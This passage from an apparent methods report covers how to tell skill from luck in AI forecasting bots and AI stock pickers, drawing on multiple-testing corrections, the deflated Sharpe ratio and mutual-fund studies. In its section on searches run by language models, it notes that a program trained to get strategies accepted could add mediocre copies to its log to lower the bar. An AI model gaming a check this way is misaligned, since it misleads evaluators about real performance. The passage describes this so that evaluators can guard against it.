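Step 3 treats every bot as exactly equal to the benchmark, even those that are clearly worse. A few weak but erratic bots can therefore raise the threshold that every bot must pass. Hansen's Superior Predictive Ability test (2005) divides each bot's lead by its standard error and leaves the average lead of clearly inferior bots below zero. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes it as less conservative than White's test. Both tests check only whether the best bot beats the benchmark. A stepwise extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf removes the bots that pass and repeats the test on the rest, so it can identify several bots that beat the benchmark.

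### The effective number of trials

Bots in the same contest often share models, prompts and news sources. Metaculus' own 65 bots made up more than a third of the spring field and used the same prompt. The twelve best of these all used the news service AskNews, as did GreeneiBot2. After surveying 39 developers from the fall 2025 contest, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding matters much more when everyone is using frontier models. Bots built on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the same misleading article. The maker of nostreambot, which finished 11th in the spring, included Grok in its mix of models because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the others.

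Comparing every bot with the same market benchmark further correlates their results, because bad luck for the market on a question increases every bot's lead. If the bots' luck and the market's luck are all independent and equally variable, any two bots' leads have a correlation of 0.5.

Correlation between bots reduces the best result expected from luck. If every pair of bots has a correlation of r, the expected best z is √(1 − r) times its value for independent bots. With r = 0.5, the best of 274 equally good bots has an expected z of 2.0 instead of 2.85. The best of 28 independent bots would have the same expected z, so the effective number of trials is 28.

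But using 28 in the Bonferroni formula would set the threshold too low. Shared luck occasionally raises all the bots' scores at once, so very high scores are more common than they would be among 28 independent bots. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% requires a threshold of about z = 3.27, which corresponds to 93 independent bots. The effective number of bots therefore depends on what it is used for.

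An evaluator can estimate the effective number by running the bootstrap above on the question-by-question scores, with each lead divided by its standard error to give a z-score. The largest z-score in each bootstrap sample, averaged over all samples, is the expected best under luck. The effective number is how many independent normal draws would have the same expected best. For a significance test, the evaluator can skip this conversion and use as the threshold the value that the largest z-score exceeds in 5% of the bootstrap samples.

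The evaluator has to account for correlation both between bots and between questions. Correlation between bots makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. Jia and Sun's simulations showed that correlation between questions makes each bot's p-value too small before any correction, which makes false positives more likely.

### Versions tried before publication

The same problem arises when a developer tests many versions of a forecaster and publishes only the best. Suppose a developer tries every combination of five prompts, five models and two bet-sizing rules, 50 versions in all (invented numbers). If none has a real advantage over the reference and their results are independent, the best has an expected z of about 2.25, and the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 92%. In the earlier example, where the difference in Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 per question,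 the best version would appear about 0.022 better than the reference after 100 questions. That is more than twice the real gain from correcting a 10-point error.

Picking the best version is sensible, but reporting its score on the questions used to pick it is a mistake. Developers also make less obvious choices, such as the dates of the backtest, the categories of questions or the treatment of missing answers. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that even the same strategy can produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, so someone who runs several programs and reports the best result has made several attempts.

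Evaluators can do this too. In the spring, Metaculus tested bot teams of many sizes against the professionals and got the best result with four bots. It declined to call four the best size because the differences among the first ten sizes were mostly noise.

If the developer kept the scores of every version, the evaluator can check how well the selection worked. Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation divides the record into blocks, picks the best version on half of the blocks and ranks it against the other versions on the remaining half, then repeats this for every possible split. The share of splits in which the chosen version ranks below the median estimates the probability of backtest overfitting.

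### The deflated Sharpe ratio

For trading strategies, Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combined a correction for the number of trials with one for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The calculation starts with the best Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the versions tried, N is the number of independent versions, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

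DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4)]

where SR is the reported ratio per period (not annualized), T is the number of periods and Φ converts a z-score back into a probability. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are, is 3 for a bell curve. Frequent small gains with rare large losses lower the result, which matters for strategies that resemble buying contracts at 95 cents.

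As an invented example, suppose a strategy has an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2 over 252 trading days, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only version tried, its DSR is 0.98. If it was the best of 50 versions whose Sharpe ratios varied only through noise, SR₀ is about 2.28 in annual terms, which is above the strategy's ratio of 2, and the DSR falls to 0.39. Over nine months, the length of FutureSearch's published stock record, the best of 50 worthless strategies would have an expected annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.6.

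In this example, a DSR of 0.95 requires an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 3.95, compared with 3.1 under Bonferroni, because the strategy has to be significantly better than SR₀, the ratio expected from the best of 50 worthless strategies. If the 50 strategies were independent and worthless, the best would reach a DSR of 0.95 only about 0.2% of the time. Merely exceeding SR₀ is weak evidence, since the best strategy would do so in about 44% of such searches.

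The DSR is closer to one minus a p-value than to the probability that a strategy is skilled, although people often describe it as that probability. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list this confusion as one of five common errors. Another is ignoring the number of trials.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst counts independent versions. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 trials into nine clusters of similar strategies and used nine as N. The reported monthly ratio was 0.09, the threshold was 0.11 and the DSR was 0.40. Counting all 2,304 trials separately, with the same variance, would have raised the threshold to about 0.25. The strategy failed either way, but a developer with a better result could pass or fail depending on the clustering, so the clustering method should be fixed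 in advance.

### Searches run by language models

Language models can now propose, backtest and revise trading strategies by themselves, which makes large searches easy. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, ran 53 such searches of 100 candidates each. In 37 of them, the program could accept a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded a threshold, SR₀, that was recalculated after every trial. It accepted none in 36 of these searches. The 16 searches without this rule all reported a strategy. On later data, the confidence interval for the selected strategies included zero in every group, so the additional strategies reported without the rule were not demonstrably profitable.

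The hundred candidates in a search behaved like only six to eight independent strategies, so most of the search explored minor variations. The correction is therefore smaller than it would be for a hundred independent strategies.

Gençay also found a way to exploit the correction. Adding a candidate with an average score raises N, which raises the threshold, but it also lowers V, which lowers the threshold by more. Starting from 100 trials, adding 100 candidates with exactly average scores lowers the threshold by about 23%. A developer, or a program trained to get strategies accepted, could therefore make its best strategy look more significant by adding copies of a mediocre strategy to the log. To prevent this, Gençay proposes setting a minimum value for V in advance and letting the threshold rise but never fall. Clustering the trials before counting them should also remove much of the advantage.

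### Requiring a t-statistic above 3

When nobody knows the number of attempts, a simpler approach is to require stronger evidence from everyone. In 2016, Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued that researchers had tested so many factors that might explain stock returns that a new one should need a t-statistic above 3, instead of the usual 2. They had counted more than 300 published factors, and researchers had presumably tried many more without publishing them.

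Under a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, requiring a one-sided t-statistic of 3 accounts for about 37 attempts. That threshold is too strict for a single forecast test registered in advance and too lenient for the best of 274 bots. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, also rejected the uniform adjustment of cutting every reported Sharpe ratio by half, because the right reduction is much larger for marginal results than for strong ones. With 50 attempts, multiplying the p-value by 50 and converting it back to a t-statistic reduces 2.5 to 0.5 (an 80% cut) but reduces 5 only to 4.2 (16%).

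Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, argued that a hurdle of 3 is too high for published research. In 156 portfolios based on published predictors, they estimated that correcting for publication bias reduced returns by only 12%, because the returns varied too much across portfolios for noise to explain the differences. They concluded that a hurdle of 1.8 was enough for predictors that could survive journal review. López de Prado and Fabozzi (2026), in *The False Discovery Rate in Finance*, object to the general approach, proving that reported results from a search can't determine the false discovery rate on their own, because different amounts of luck can produce the same published numbers. This objection applies more strongly to AI forecasting companies, which face no journal review and rarely disclose their failures.

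A forecaster can pass the hurdle and still do much worse on new data. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, trained a model to predict stock moves from news and tested it on two quarters of 2025. In the later quarter, its predictions had a t-statistic of 3.6. On 2026 data that the researchers had kept sealed, the t-statistic was 1.7 and the correlation with returns had fallen by more than two thirds. Some trading conditions that they had selected on the 2025 data, with Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8, also failed on the 2026 data. Changes in the market may explain part of the decline.

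### When the number of attempts is unknown

The best solution is to record every version evaluated in a log that the developer can't edit. Dehkordi and colleagues recorded every version they evaluated and used the count to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio. A version belongs in the count if the developer saw its result and could have published it, which excludes prompts discarded before anyone scored them.

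Without a log, an evaluator can look for a minimum number of attempts. Public leaderboards show some of them. Preseen, for example, had two bots in the top five in the spring, and an announcement might mention only one. An evaluator can also use bills from model providers. If a developer spent $20,000 on backtests costing $200 each (invented figures), it ran about 100.

The evaluator can also divide 0.05 by the p-value to find the largest number of attempts at which the result still passes a Bonferroni correction. FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 5 had a p-value below 0.001, so it would remain significant even if it was the best of 50 versions. That margin is reasonable if the company tested a handful of versions on those questions, but not if a program searched through hundreds.

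By the same calculation, the Kalshi gain Alexander described would pass if up to 2,850 accounts had tried something similar, given the earlier limit of 1 in 57,000 for a single $35 deposit. Alexander doesn't say how many attempts were made for this claim or for the 25% stock return, and the stock claim also lacks the p-value needed for this calculation.

If the plausible number of attempts exceeds the limit, or the developer refuses to disclose anything about that number, the evaluator should treat the result as a reason to test the system on new questions, with one version fixed beforehand.

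## Estimating how many forecasters in a field are skilled

The corrections for multiple attempts limit how many lucky bots an evaluator declares skilled, but they don't estimate how many bots in the field are skilled, because a skilled bot with a short record can easily fail the test. Economists have studied the same problem in mutual funds, thousands of which try to beat the stock market, and their methods partly apply to forecasting bots.

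### Subtracting the lucky winners

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) divides funds into three groups by their true alpha after fees and trading costs. Skilled funds have a positive alpha, zero-alpha funds pick stocks just well enough to cover their costs, and unskilled funds don't cover them. A fund's true alpha can't be observed, so the paper uses the p-value from a two-sided test of whether each fund's alpha differs from zero.

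If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Funds with large positive or negative alphas mostly have p-values near 0. Above a high enough cutoff, λ, nearly all the p-values should therefore belong to zero-alpha funds. With a cutoff of 0.6, 40% of the zero-alpha funds should lie above it, so dividing the share of all p-values above 0.6 by 0.4 gives the share of zero-alpha funds in the whole field. In general,

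π0 = (share of p-values above λ) / (1 − λ).

If 30% of the p-values exceed 0.6, for example, π0 is 75%.

The next step is to count the winners, meaning funds with a positive estimated alpha that is significant at some level γ. A share γ of the zero-alpha funds will be significant by luck, half of them winners and half losers. So

expected lucky winners = π0 × γ/2

and the estimated share of skilled winners is the observed share of significant winners minus this figure.

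Barras and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which 75% of funds have zero alpha, 23% are unskilled and 2% are skilled. The skilled funds' t-statistics average 3. At a γ of 10%, a fund counts as a significant winner if its t-statistic is above 1.65, which is true of 5% of the zero-alpha funds and 91% of the skilled ones. These winners make up 5.6% of all funds. The expected share of lucky winners is 75% × 5% = 3.75% of all funds, or about two thirds of the significant winners. Subtracting 3.75% from 5.6% gives an estimate of 1.85% skilled funds, close to the true 2%.

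Earlier studies either counted every significant winner as skilled (5.6% here) or assumed that all funds had zero alpha, which would mean subtracting 5% as lucky winners and leaving 0.6%. The rough check on Polymarket's "skilled winners" in an earlier section relied on the second assumption, because it multiplied the number of eligible accounts by 5%.

### Results for 2,076 funds

Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 actively managed American stock funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2006. They calculated alpha with a model that removes the returns from four common factors, which the next section explains.

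| Returns used | Zero-alpha | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After expenses, over each fund's life | 75.4% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| After expenses, in separate five-year periods | 72.2% | 25.4% | 2.4% |
| Before expenses, over each fund's life | 85.9% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The estimate of 0.6% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, so it is consistent with no funds being skilled. Counting winners without correcting for luck would have suggested many more skilled funds. At a γ of 20%, 170 funds (8.2%) were significant winners, but luck alone should have produced 7.6%.

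The skilled share was 14.4% at the end of 1989. Barras and colleagues found no skilled funds among the 1,328 created since, and the older funds also did worse after 1996. They suggest that the market had become harder to beat or that many of the new managers lacked ability. Bots and their competitors change much faster than the fund industry did, so an estimate from one forecasting season may not hold for the next.

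The method can also help choose funds, although it can't identify which winners are skilled. At the end of each year, Barras and colleagues tested every fund on its previous five years. They chose the significance level that brought the estimated share of lucky funds among the winners closest to a target of 10%, and held those winners for a year. From 1980 to 2006, this portfolio had an alpha of 1.45% a year after expenses (p = 0.04). With a 90% target, alpha fell to 0.39%. The portfolio with the 10% target often missed it, and its estimated share of lucky funds averaged 41.5%, because several years had too few skilled funds. Only 37% of its funds still qualified one year later, and 3% after three years.

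### Applying the method to 200 bots

Suppose an evaluator compares each of 200 bots with a fixed reference on the same questions and gets 72 p-values above 0.6 (all numbers here are invented). That is 36% of the field, so π0 is 0.36/0.4 = 90%. At a γ of 10%, the expected number of lucky winners is 200 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 9. If 16 bots are significant winners, the evaluator estimates that 7 of them are skilled, but would still have to test all 16 on new questions to find out which.

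The estimate is rough even if the bots' results are independent. Barras and colleagues give the standard error of π0 as √(s(1 − s)/M)/(1 − λ), where s is the share of p-values above the cutoff λ and M is the number of forecasters. The standard error is about 8.5 percentage points for the 200 bots, compared with 2.5 for the 2,076 funds. The 95% interval for the bots' π0 therefore runs from 73% to 100%, the maximum.

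Uncertainty about π0 has a limited effect on the estimated number of skilled winners, because the expected number of lucky winners only varies from about 7 to 10 across that whole interval. But the actual number of lucky winners can differ from the expected number by several bots, and the estimate of 7 skilled winners has a standard error of about 4. If none of the 200 bots had any skill, there would still be a 4% chance of 16 or more significant winners.

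The evaluator has to use two-sided p-values. In a one-sided test of whether a bot beats the reference, bots that are clearly worse have p-values near 1. The formula would count them as equal to the reference, and the estimate of π0 could exceed 100%.

### What counts as zero skill

The estimated share of skilled funds depends heavily on the baseline for zero skill. Measuring returns before expenses instead of after raised the share from 0.6% to 9.6%, although the managers had picked the same stocks. The choice of baseline can matter just as much for bots.

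Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued on theoretical grounds in 2004 that investors put money into successful funds until the funds become too large to beat the market after costs, which would leave many funds with an alpha near zero. Nothing similar pulls a bot's accuracy toward the market's, because a bot doesn't forecast worse when more people read its forecasts.

A bot with no information beyond the market price will usually score worse than the market, because its departures from the price are mostly errors. Only a bot that copies the price is certain to match the market's score, and the evaluator should exclude such bots because they have no score differences to test. Among the rest, there may be almost none whose true difference from the market is exactly zero. In that case, π0 mostly measures the share of bots too close to the market for the test to detect a difference.

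Trading profits have a more natural zero, the expected profit at fair prices, but the evaluator needs to say whether the test includes fees.

Peer scores are a poor reference because they sum to zero across the entrants. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, make the same point about investors. Before costs, active investors as a group earn the market return, so one investor's positive alpha comes at the expense of others. Similarly, unless all the bots in a contest scored this way are equally good, some will be truly above average, even if every bot forecasts worse than the market. Adding 50 careless bots would lower the average, so more of the other bots would count as skilled.

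A better reference is whatever the buyer would use without the bot. For a trader, that is the market price at the time of each forecast. For a ministry with a free crowd forecast, it is that forecast. A bot could easily be skilled by the ministry's standard but not by the trader's.

### Bots that share models

The standard error of 8.5 points assumes that bots are independent. Barras and colleagues were not very worried about dependence between funds, because pairs of funds had an average correlation of only 0.08 in their returns once the four factors were removed, and 15% of pairs had no month in common. But bots in a tournament answer the same questions at the same time, and many use the same models and news services.

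The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that γ is 10%, that all 200 bots are exactly equal to the reference, and that the correlation between two bots' leads over the reference is the same for every pair. The expected number of lucky winners is 10 in every row.

| Correlation between two bots' leads | Standard error of π0 | Standard deviation of the number of lucky winners |
|---|---|---|
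| 0 | 9 points | 3 |
| 0.08 | 10 points | 7 |
| 0.5 | 36 points | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible because the reference's luck alone could produce it, as the previous section explained, and shared models would raise it further. At that correlation, π0 gives almost no information about the field, and 16 significant winners would be unremarkable.

Correlation between forecasters adds variance to the estimate of π0 roughly in proportion to the square of the correlation, so a few groups of very similar forecasters can add more variance than a low average correlation suggests. This may be one reason why Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found a larger problem in the fund data than Barras and colleagues did. In Barras and colleagues' main simulation of dependent funds, the intervals for the three shares were 1.5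 to 2.2 times as wide as with independent funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou estimated each fund's exposure to shared influences separately, and their intervals were 4.6 to 7.5 times as wide.

Researchers who study funds also have the advantage of a factor model. According to *A Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing Procedure with Application to Mutual Fund Selection* (2014), assuming that funds' test results are only weakly dependent means assuming that the model captures almost all the variation in their returns. Forecasting has no established equivalent. An evaluator could remove much of the shared luck by subtracting the average bot's lead over the market on each question, but this would compare each bot with the average bot instead of the market, which brings back the problem with peer scores.

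### Skilled forecasters the method misses

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou's main objection is that the method requires all p-values above the cutoff to belong to zero-alpha funds. A fund with a small but real alpha often has a high p-value because monthly returns are noisy. The method counts such funds as zero-alpha, which makes π0 too high and the skilled share too low.

They simulated funds with realistic noise and record lengths, which averaged 180 months. The method classed 65% of funds with a true alpha of 2% or −2% a year as zero-alpha, though an alpha of that size makes a large difference to an investor. It made the same error for 90% of funds with alphas of 1% or −1%, and for about 30% even when alphas were 3.5% or −3.5%. The method had performed well in Barras and colleagues' own simulations partly because they gave every fund 384 months of returns and assumed that all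 nonzero alphas were above 3% in size.

A rough calculation shows where the 65% comes from. With 180 months of returns, the standard error of a typical fund's alpha is about 0.167% a month. A fund with a true alpha of 2% a year earns about the same amount a month, so its t-statistic averages about 1. Such a fund has a p-value above 0.5 about 32% of the time, and dividing by 1 − 0.5 gives about 65%.

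The published results could therefore have come from very different populations. In one simulation, only 6% of funds had zero alpha and the rest had alphas of 1% or −1%, but the method put the zero-alpha share at 80%. The results before and after expenses also look inconsistent. If 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, which average about 1% a year, at least 75% should have had a positive alpha before expenses, but the method put that share at about 10%.

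Adding more funds doesn't correct the bias. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou compare this to weighing people on a biased scale, where the average stays wrong however many people are weighed. Longer records reduce the bias, but slowly. In a simulation where 9% of funds had zero alpha and the rest had alphas of 1% or −1%, the estimated share with zero alpha was still 36% with 2,000 months of returns.

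Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, reproduced these results but replied that reasonable changes to both teams' assumptions would make the bias considerably smaller. With data through 2018, they estimated a 32% chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2%, instead of 65%. They agreed that anyone using the method in finance should look carefully at how the data arise, especially in small samples.

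Forecasting tournaments are small samples because each bot answers few questions. In an earlier example, correcting a 10-point error improved the Brier score by 0.01 per question on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 questions, a bot with this advantage has an average t-statistic of 1, the same as the fund with an alpha of 2% and 180 months of returns. The table applies the same calculation to longer contests, assuming independent questions and a cutoff of 0.5.

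| Questions | Average t-statistic | Share of such bots counted as having zero skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 784 | 2.8 | 3% |

If half the bots in a 100-question contest had this advantage and the other half equaled the reference, the method would on average estimate π0 at 82% instead of 50%. Before using the method, an evaluator should simulate a field in which some bots have the smallest advantage that would matter to the buyer, and check what share of those bots it detects. In most single-season tournaments, it is safer to describe π0 as the share of bots that the test can't distinguish from the reference.

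### Two bootstraps that disagreed

Another approach is to simulate the whole field as if no one in it had skill, then compare the simulated results with the real ones. *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?* (Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues, 2006) did this for American stock funds from 1975 to 2002 and concluded that a sizable minority of managers could more than cover their costs. Fama and French used a similar method for 1984 to 2006 and found that few could.

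Both teams estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from the fund's returns, which left a history with the same ups and downs but no skill. They then drew new histories at random from the adjusted data and estimated the alphas again, repeating this many times. If the best real funds did better than the best simulated ones in nearly every run, luck would be a poor explanation. Kosowski and colleagues reported in a 2005 working paper that 29 of the 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns had an alpha above 10% a year, compared with the nine expected from luck alone.

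One difference was how they drew the histories. Kosowski and colleagues separately shuffled the part of each fund's return that the factors didn't explain. Fama and French drew the same calendar months for every fund. This matters if, for example, many funds hold the same technology stocks and all benefit when those stocks do unexpectedly well. Drawing the same months for every fund keeps this shared luck in the histories. Shuffling each fund separately removes it, so funds that were lucky together can look skilled.

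The teams also chose funds and periods differently. Kosowski and colleagues required 60 months of returns, which favors funds that survived. Fama and French required only eight months, but left out a fund's returns from before it first reached $5 million in assets. Fama and French tested how much each choice mattered using the fund at the 95th percentile, which did better than 95% of the others. They counted how often its t-statistic exceeded the t-statistic at the same rank in the simulations.

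| How the simulation drew returns | Funds included | Period | Runs in which the real figure was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | 60 months or more | 1975–2002 | Over 99% |
| Same months for all funds | 60 months or more | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Same months for all funds | Fama and French's rules | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Same months for all funds | Fama and French's rules | 1984–2006 | 24% |

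All four rows use returns after expenses and a four-factor model. Drawing the same months for all funds is enough to turn overwhelming evidence of skill into an unremarkable result. The period studied also has a large effect, perhaps because skilled managers were more common in earlier years or because the older data are less reliable.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. When no fund had skill, Kosowski and colleagues' test at the 5% level should have falsely detected skill 5% of the time. It did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the ranking it examined. Fama and French's test often missed real skill. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds a substantial alpha, the test detected skill at most 15% of the time, even at the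 more lenient 10% level.

The low power comes from funds with short records. A fund with 23 months of returns may have only 11 in a simulated history, because many of the months drawn are from before or after the fund existed. With so few months, extreme t-statistics are common even without skill, which makes skilled funds in the real data hard to distinguish from lucky ones. Harvey and Liu recommend keeping the shared months but dropping funds with short records or implausibly large simulated t-statistics. With these changes, the evidence for skilled funds is stronger than in one of the two original studies and weaker than in the other.

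For a field of bots, an evaluator should likewise draw the same events for every bot. The evaluator can follow the previous section's procedure for testing the best bot, but record the number of significant winners in each simulated contest instead of the largest lead. If the real contest has 16 significant winners and a fifth of the simulated ones have at least 16, there is little evidence that any of the bots are skilled. Bots that answered few questions cause the same problem as short-lived funds, so the evaluator should set a minimum number of answers beforehand. Requiring several seasons of results would be a mistake, because developers are more likely to keep entering bots that have done well.

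### Estimating how much skill varies

Fama and French also tried an approach that doesn't require any fund to have an alpha of exactly zero. They assumed that true alphas before expenses followed a bell curve centered on zero, simulated results for different widths of the curve, and chose the width that best matched the real results. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fit the full sample. This implies that about 16% of funds had a true alpha above 1.25%, and about 2.3% had one above 2.5%.

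A simpler version for bots compares how much their scores differ with how much they would differ by luck. Suppose 200 bots answer 100 questions, and their average leads over the market's Brier score have a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0125 (invented numbers). If each lead has a standard error of 0.010 and the bots' luck is independent, the standard deviation of their true leads is

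√(0.0125² − 0.010²) = 0.0075.

If the true leads follow a bell curve, about 25% of the bots, or 50, are better than the market. Only about 18 are better by more than 0.005, so the evaluator should also say how large a lead counts as skill.

If shared luck gives the bots' leads a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise variance is common to all the bots and adds nothing to the differences between them. The true leads must then vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.0103, and the estimated share of bots that beat the market rises to 31%. But shared luck also moves the whole field up or down relative to the market, with a standard error of about 0.007. If the field's true mean were one standard error below the observed −0.005, only 12% of the bots would be better than the market, and if it were one standard error above, 58% would be. Adding more questions to the contest would narrow that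 range, but adding more bots would not.

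## Separating stock-picking skill from market and factor exposure

The mutual-fund studies in the previous section measured skill by alpha, and evaluators of AI stock pickers need the same measure. A system that buys risky stocks will beat the index in a rising market without any ability to forecast. The earlier tests for luck would not catch this, because the gain recurs whenever the market rises.

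### How the regression works

An analyst estimates alpha with a regression, which finds the mix of factor returns that best matches the portfolio's ups and downs. In the four-factor model that Mark Carhart published in 1997, the equation is

portfolio return − cash = alpha + b × (market − cash) + s × size + v × value + m × momentum + noise.

The size factor is the return of small companies' stocks minus that of large companies' stocks. Value is the return of stocks that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value, minus that of expensive "growth" stocks. Momentum is the return of the past year's best-performing stocks minus that of the worst-performing ones. The coefficients b, s, v and m are the portfolio's exposures, and b is usually called beta. A portfolio of very large companies has a negative exposure to size.

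Fama and French's 2015 five-factor model keeps the market, size and value factors and adds two more. One is the return of profitable companies minus that of unprofitable ones, and the other is the return of companies that invest cautiously minus that of companies that expand aggressively. The model leaves out momentum, so many researchers add it back as a sixth factor.

Suppose a portfolio gains 30% in a year when the market gains 20% and cash earns 4% (all numbers here are invented). It has beaten the market by 10 percentage points and cash by 26.

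| Factor | Factor's return | Portfolio's exposure | Return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market minus cash | 16% | 1.2 | 19.2% |
| Size | −2% | −0.5 | 1.0% |
| Value | −5% | −0.5 | 2.5% |
| Momentum | 6% | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Total | | | 25.7% |

Alpha is 26% − 25.7% = 0.3%. The portfolio held large, expensive, recently rising stocks and moved more than the market did, and a simple rule could have done the same. With the same beta but the market as the only factor, alpha would have been 6.8%.

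The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the length of the record. Ignoring the small extra error from estimating the exposures,

t-statistic = alpha × √years / annual volatility of the noise.

If the part of a portfolio's return not explained by market and factor exposure has an annual volatility of 10%, an alpha estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Using daily instead of monthly returns makes the exposure estimates more precise but barely improves the alpha estimate, because the average return still comes from the same year.

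### A model that rated 1,000 stocks every night

In January 2026, Chen and Pu published a test in which the answers could not have leaked, because they collected each forecast before the market opened. Every night from April 2025, they asked the web version of a leading American language model, with search switched on, to rate each stock in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest American companies. The ratings ran from −5 to +5 and covered periods from one day to one year. Chen and Pu then simulated buying the 20 stocks with the highest one-day ratings, weighted by market value, at each opening auction and replacing them the next morning.

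The top 20 gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for the six factors, the portfolio had an alpha of 0.184% a day (t = 2.46), or about 46% a year. Broader portfolios had lower alphas.

| Stocks held | Daily alpha | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.188% | 2.21 |
| Top 20 | 0.184% | 2.46 |
| Top 50 | 0.158% | 2.34 |
| Top 100 | 0.118% | 2.00 |

When Chen and Pu sorted the stocks into groups of 20, alpha was close to zero by about the fifth or sixth group. The lowest-rated stocks did not do significantly worse than their exposures predicted. Chen and Pu suggest that companies publicize good news and obscure bad news, so a model that reads the web can find winners more easily than losers.

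Trading costs would not have removed the profit for a small investor. The portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks each day, but the gap between buying and selling prices averaged only 0.016%, which implies a cost of about 0.01% a day.

The number of tests is a more serious problem. The paper covers at least four widths and four rating periods, which makes at least 16 possible portfolios of top-rated stocks and as many of bottom-rated ones. For the top 20, the weekly and monthly ratings gave t-statistics of 2.32 and 2.20, and the quarterly ratings gave 1.30. The 16 top-rated portfolios share many stocks, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. If the effective number is five, which is only a guess, a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value from 0.014 to about 0.07.

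More data would help, because the t-statistic grows with the square root of time if alpha and the noise stay the same. Raising it from 2.46 to 3, the hurdle discussed earlier, would require (3/2.46)² ≈ 1.5 times as much data, or about 13 months instead of nine. Chen and Pu said they would keep updating their dataset, and data through May 2026 would cover 13 months. The months after publication are also the fairest test, because nobody could have used them to decide which portfolio to emphasize.

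The paper's tables disagree with its text, so it is safer to repeat the regression from the daily returns. For the same top-20 portfolio, the tables give a daily alpha of 0.334% and a t-statistic of 2.96 over 158 days. That result would remain significant after correcting for five tests, with a corrected p-value below 0.02. But it amounts to 84% a year, and the larger of the two estimates is nearly twice the smaller.

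The portfolio's estimated beta of 0.30 also looks too low. The stocks most often in the top 20 were Broadcom (63% of days), Nvidia (61%) and Microsoft (54%), and weighting by market value puts most of the money in such large companies, so one would expect a beta of 1 or more. Chen and Pu conclude that the model prefers defensive stocks, but in their tables the 100 lowest-rated stocks also have a beta of only about 0.4, even though the market as a whole has a beta of 1 by definition.

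Mismatched timing could explain this. The portfolio's returns run from one morning's opening to the next, but the standard published factors run from close to close. If Chen and Pu used those factors, each day's market return leaves out the following night, which the portfolio's return includes. This would push the estimated beta toward zero and count some of the market's gains as alpha. The market returned roughly 0.1% a day more than cash in this period. If the true beta was 1, the market would account for another 0.07 percentage points a day, and alpha would fall to about 0.11%. The t-statistic could rise or fall, because a better fit would also reduce the noise in the alpha estimate.

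Adding the next day's market return to the regression would show how much the timing mismatch matters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which tests trading signals from language models, avoids the mismatch by measuring each factor over the same trading days as the position. It also keeps all calls made on the same date together when resampling.

### The claim of beating the market by 25%

Alexander reported this claim without giving a time period or volatility. If the founder meant an alpha of 25% a year and the noise had an annual volatility of 20%, the t-statistic would reach 2 after (2 × 20/25)² = 2.6 years and 3 after 5.8 years. The portfolio was 11 months old, so its t-statistic would be about 1.2.

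Alexander links to the company's own results. By August 10, 2026, just over a year after the start, FutureSearch reported the following.

| | Paper portfolio | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Annual volatility | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Beta | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Alpha per year | 10.9% | 0% |

The portfolio was ahead of the index by 4 percentage points, not 25. The founder may have meant the portfolio's total return or its alpha at the time.

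The founder's description of the portfolio as "market-neutral" is also inaccurate if it means that market moves didn't affect returns. The portfolio had equal amounts of money in purchases and in short positions (bets against a stock), but the stocks it bought moved more with the market than the stocks it shorted. Its beta was 0.51, so when the market rose, the portfolio tended to rise about half as much.

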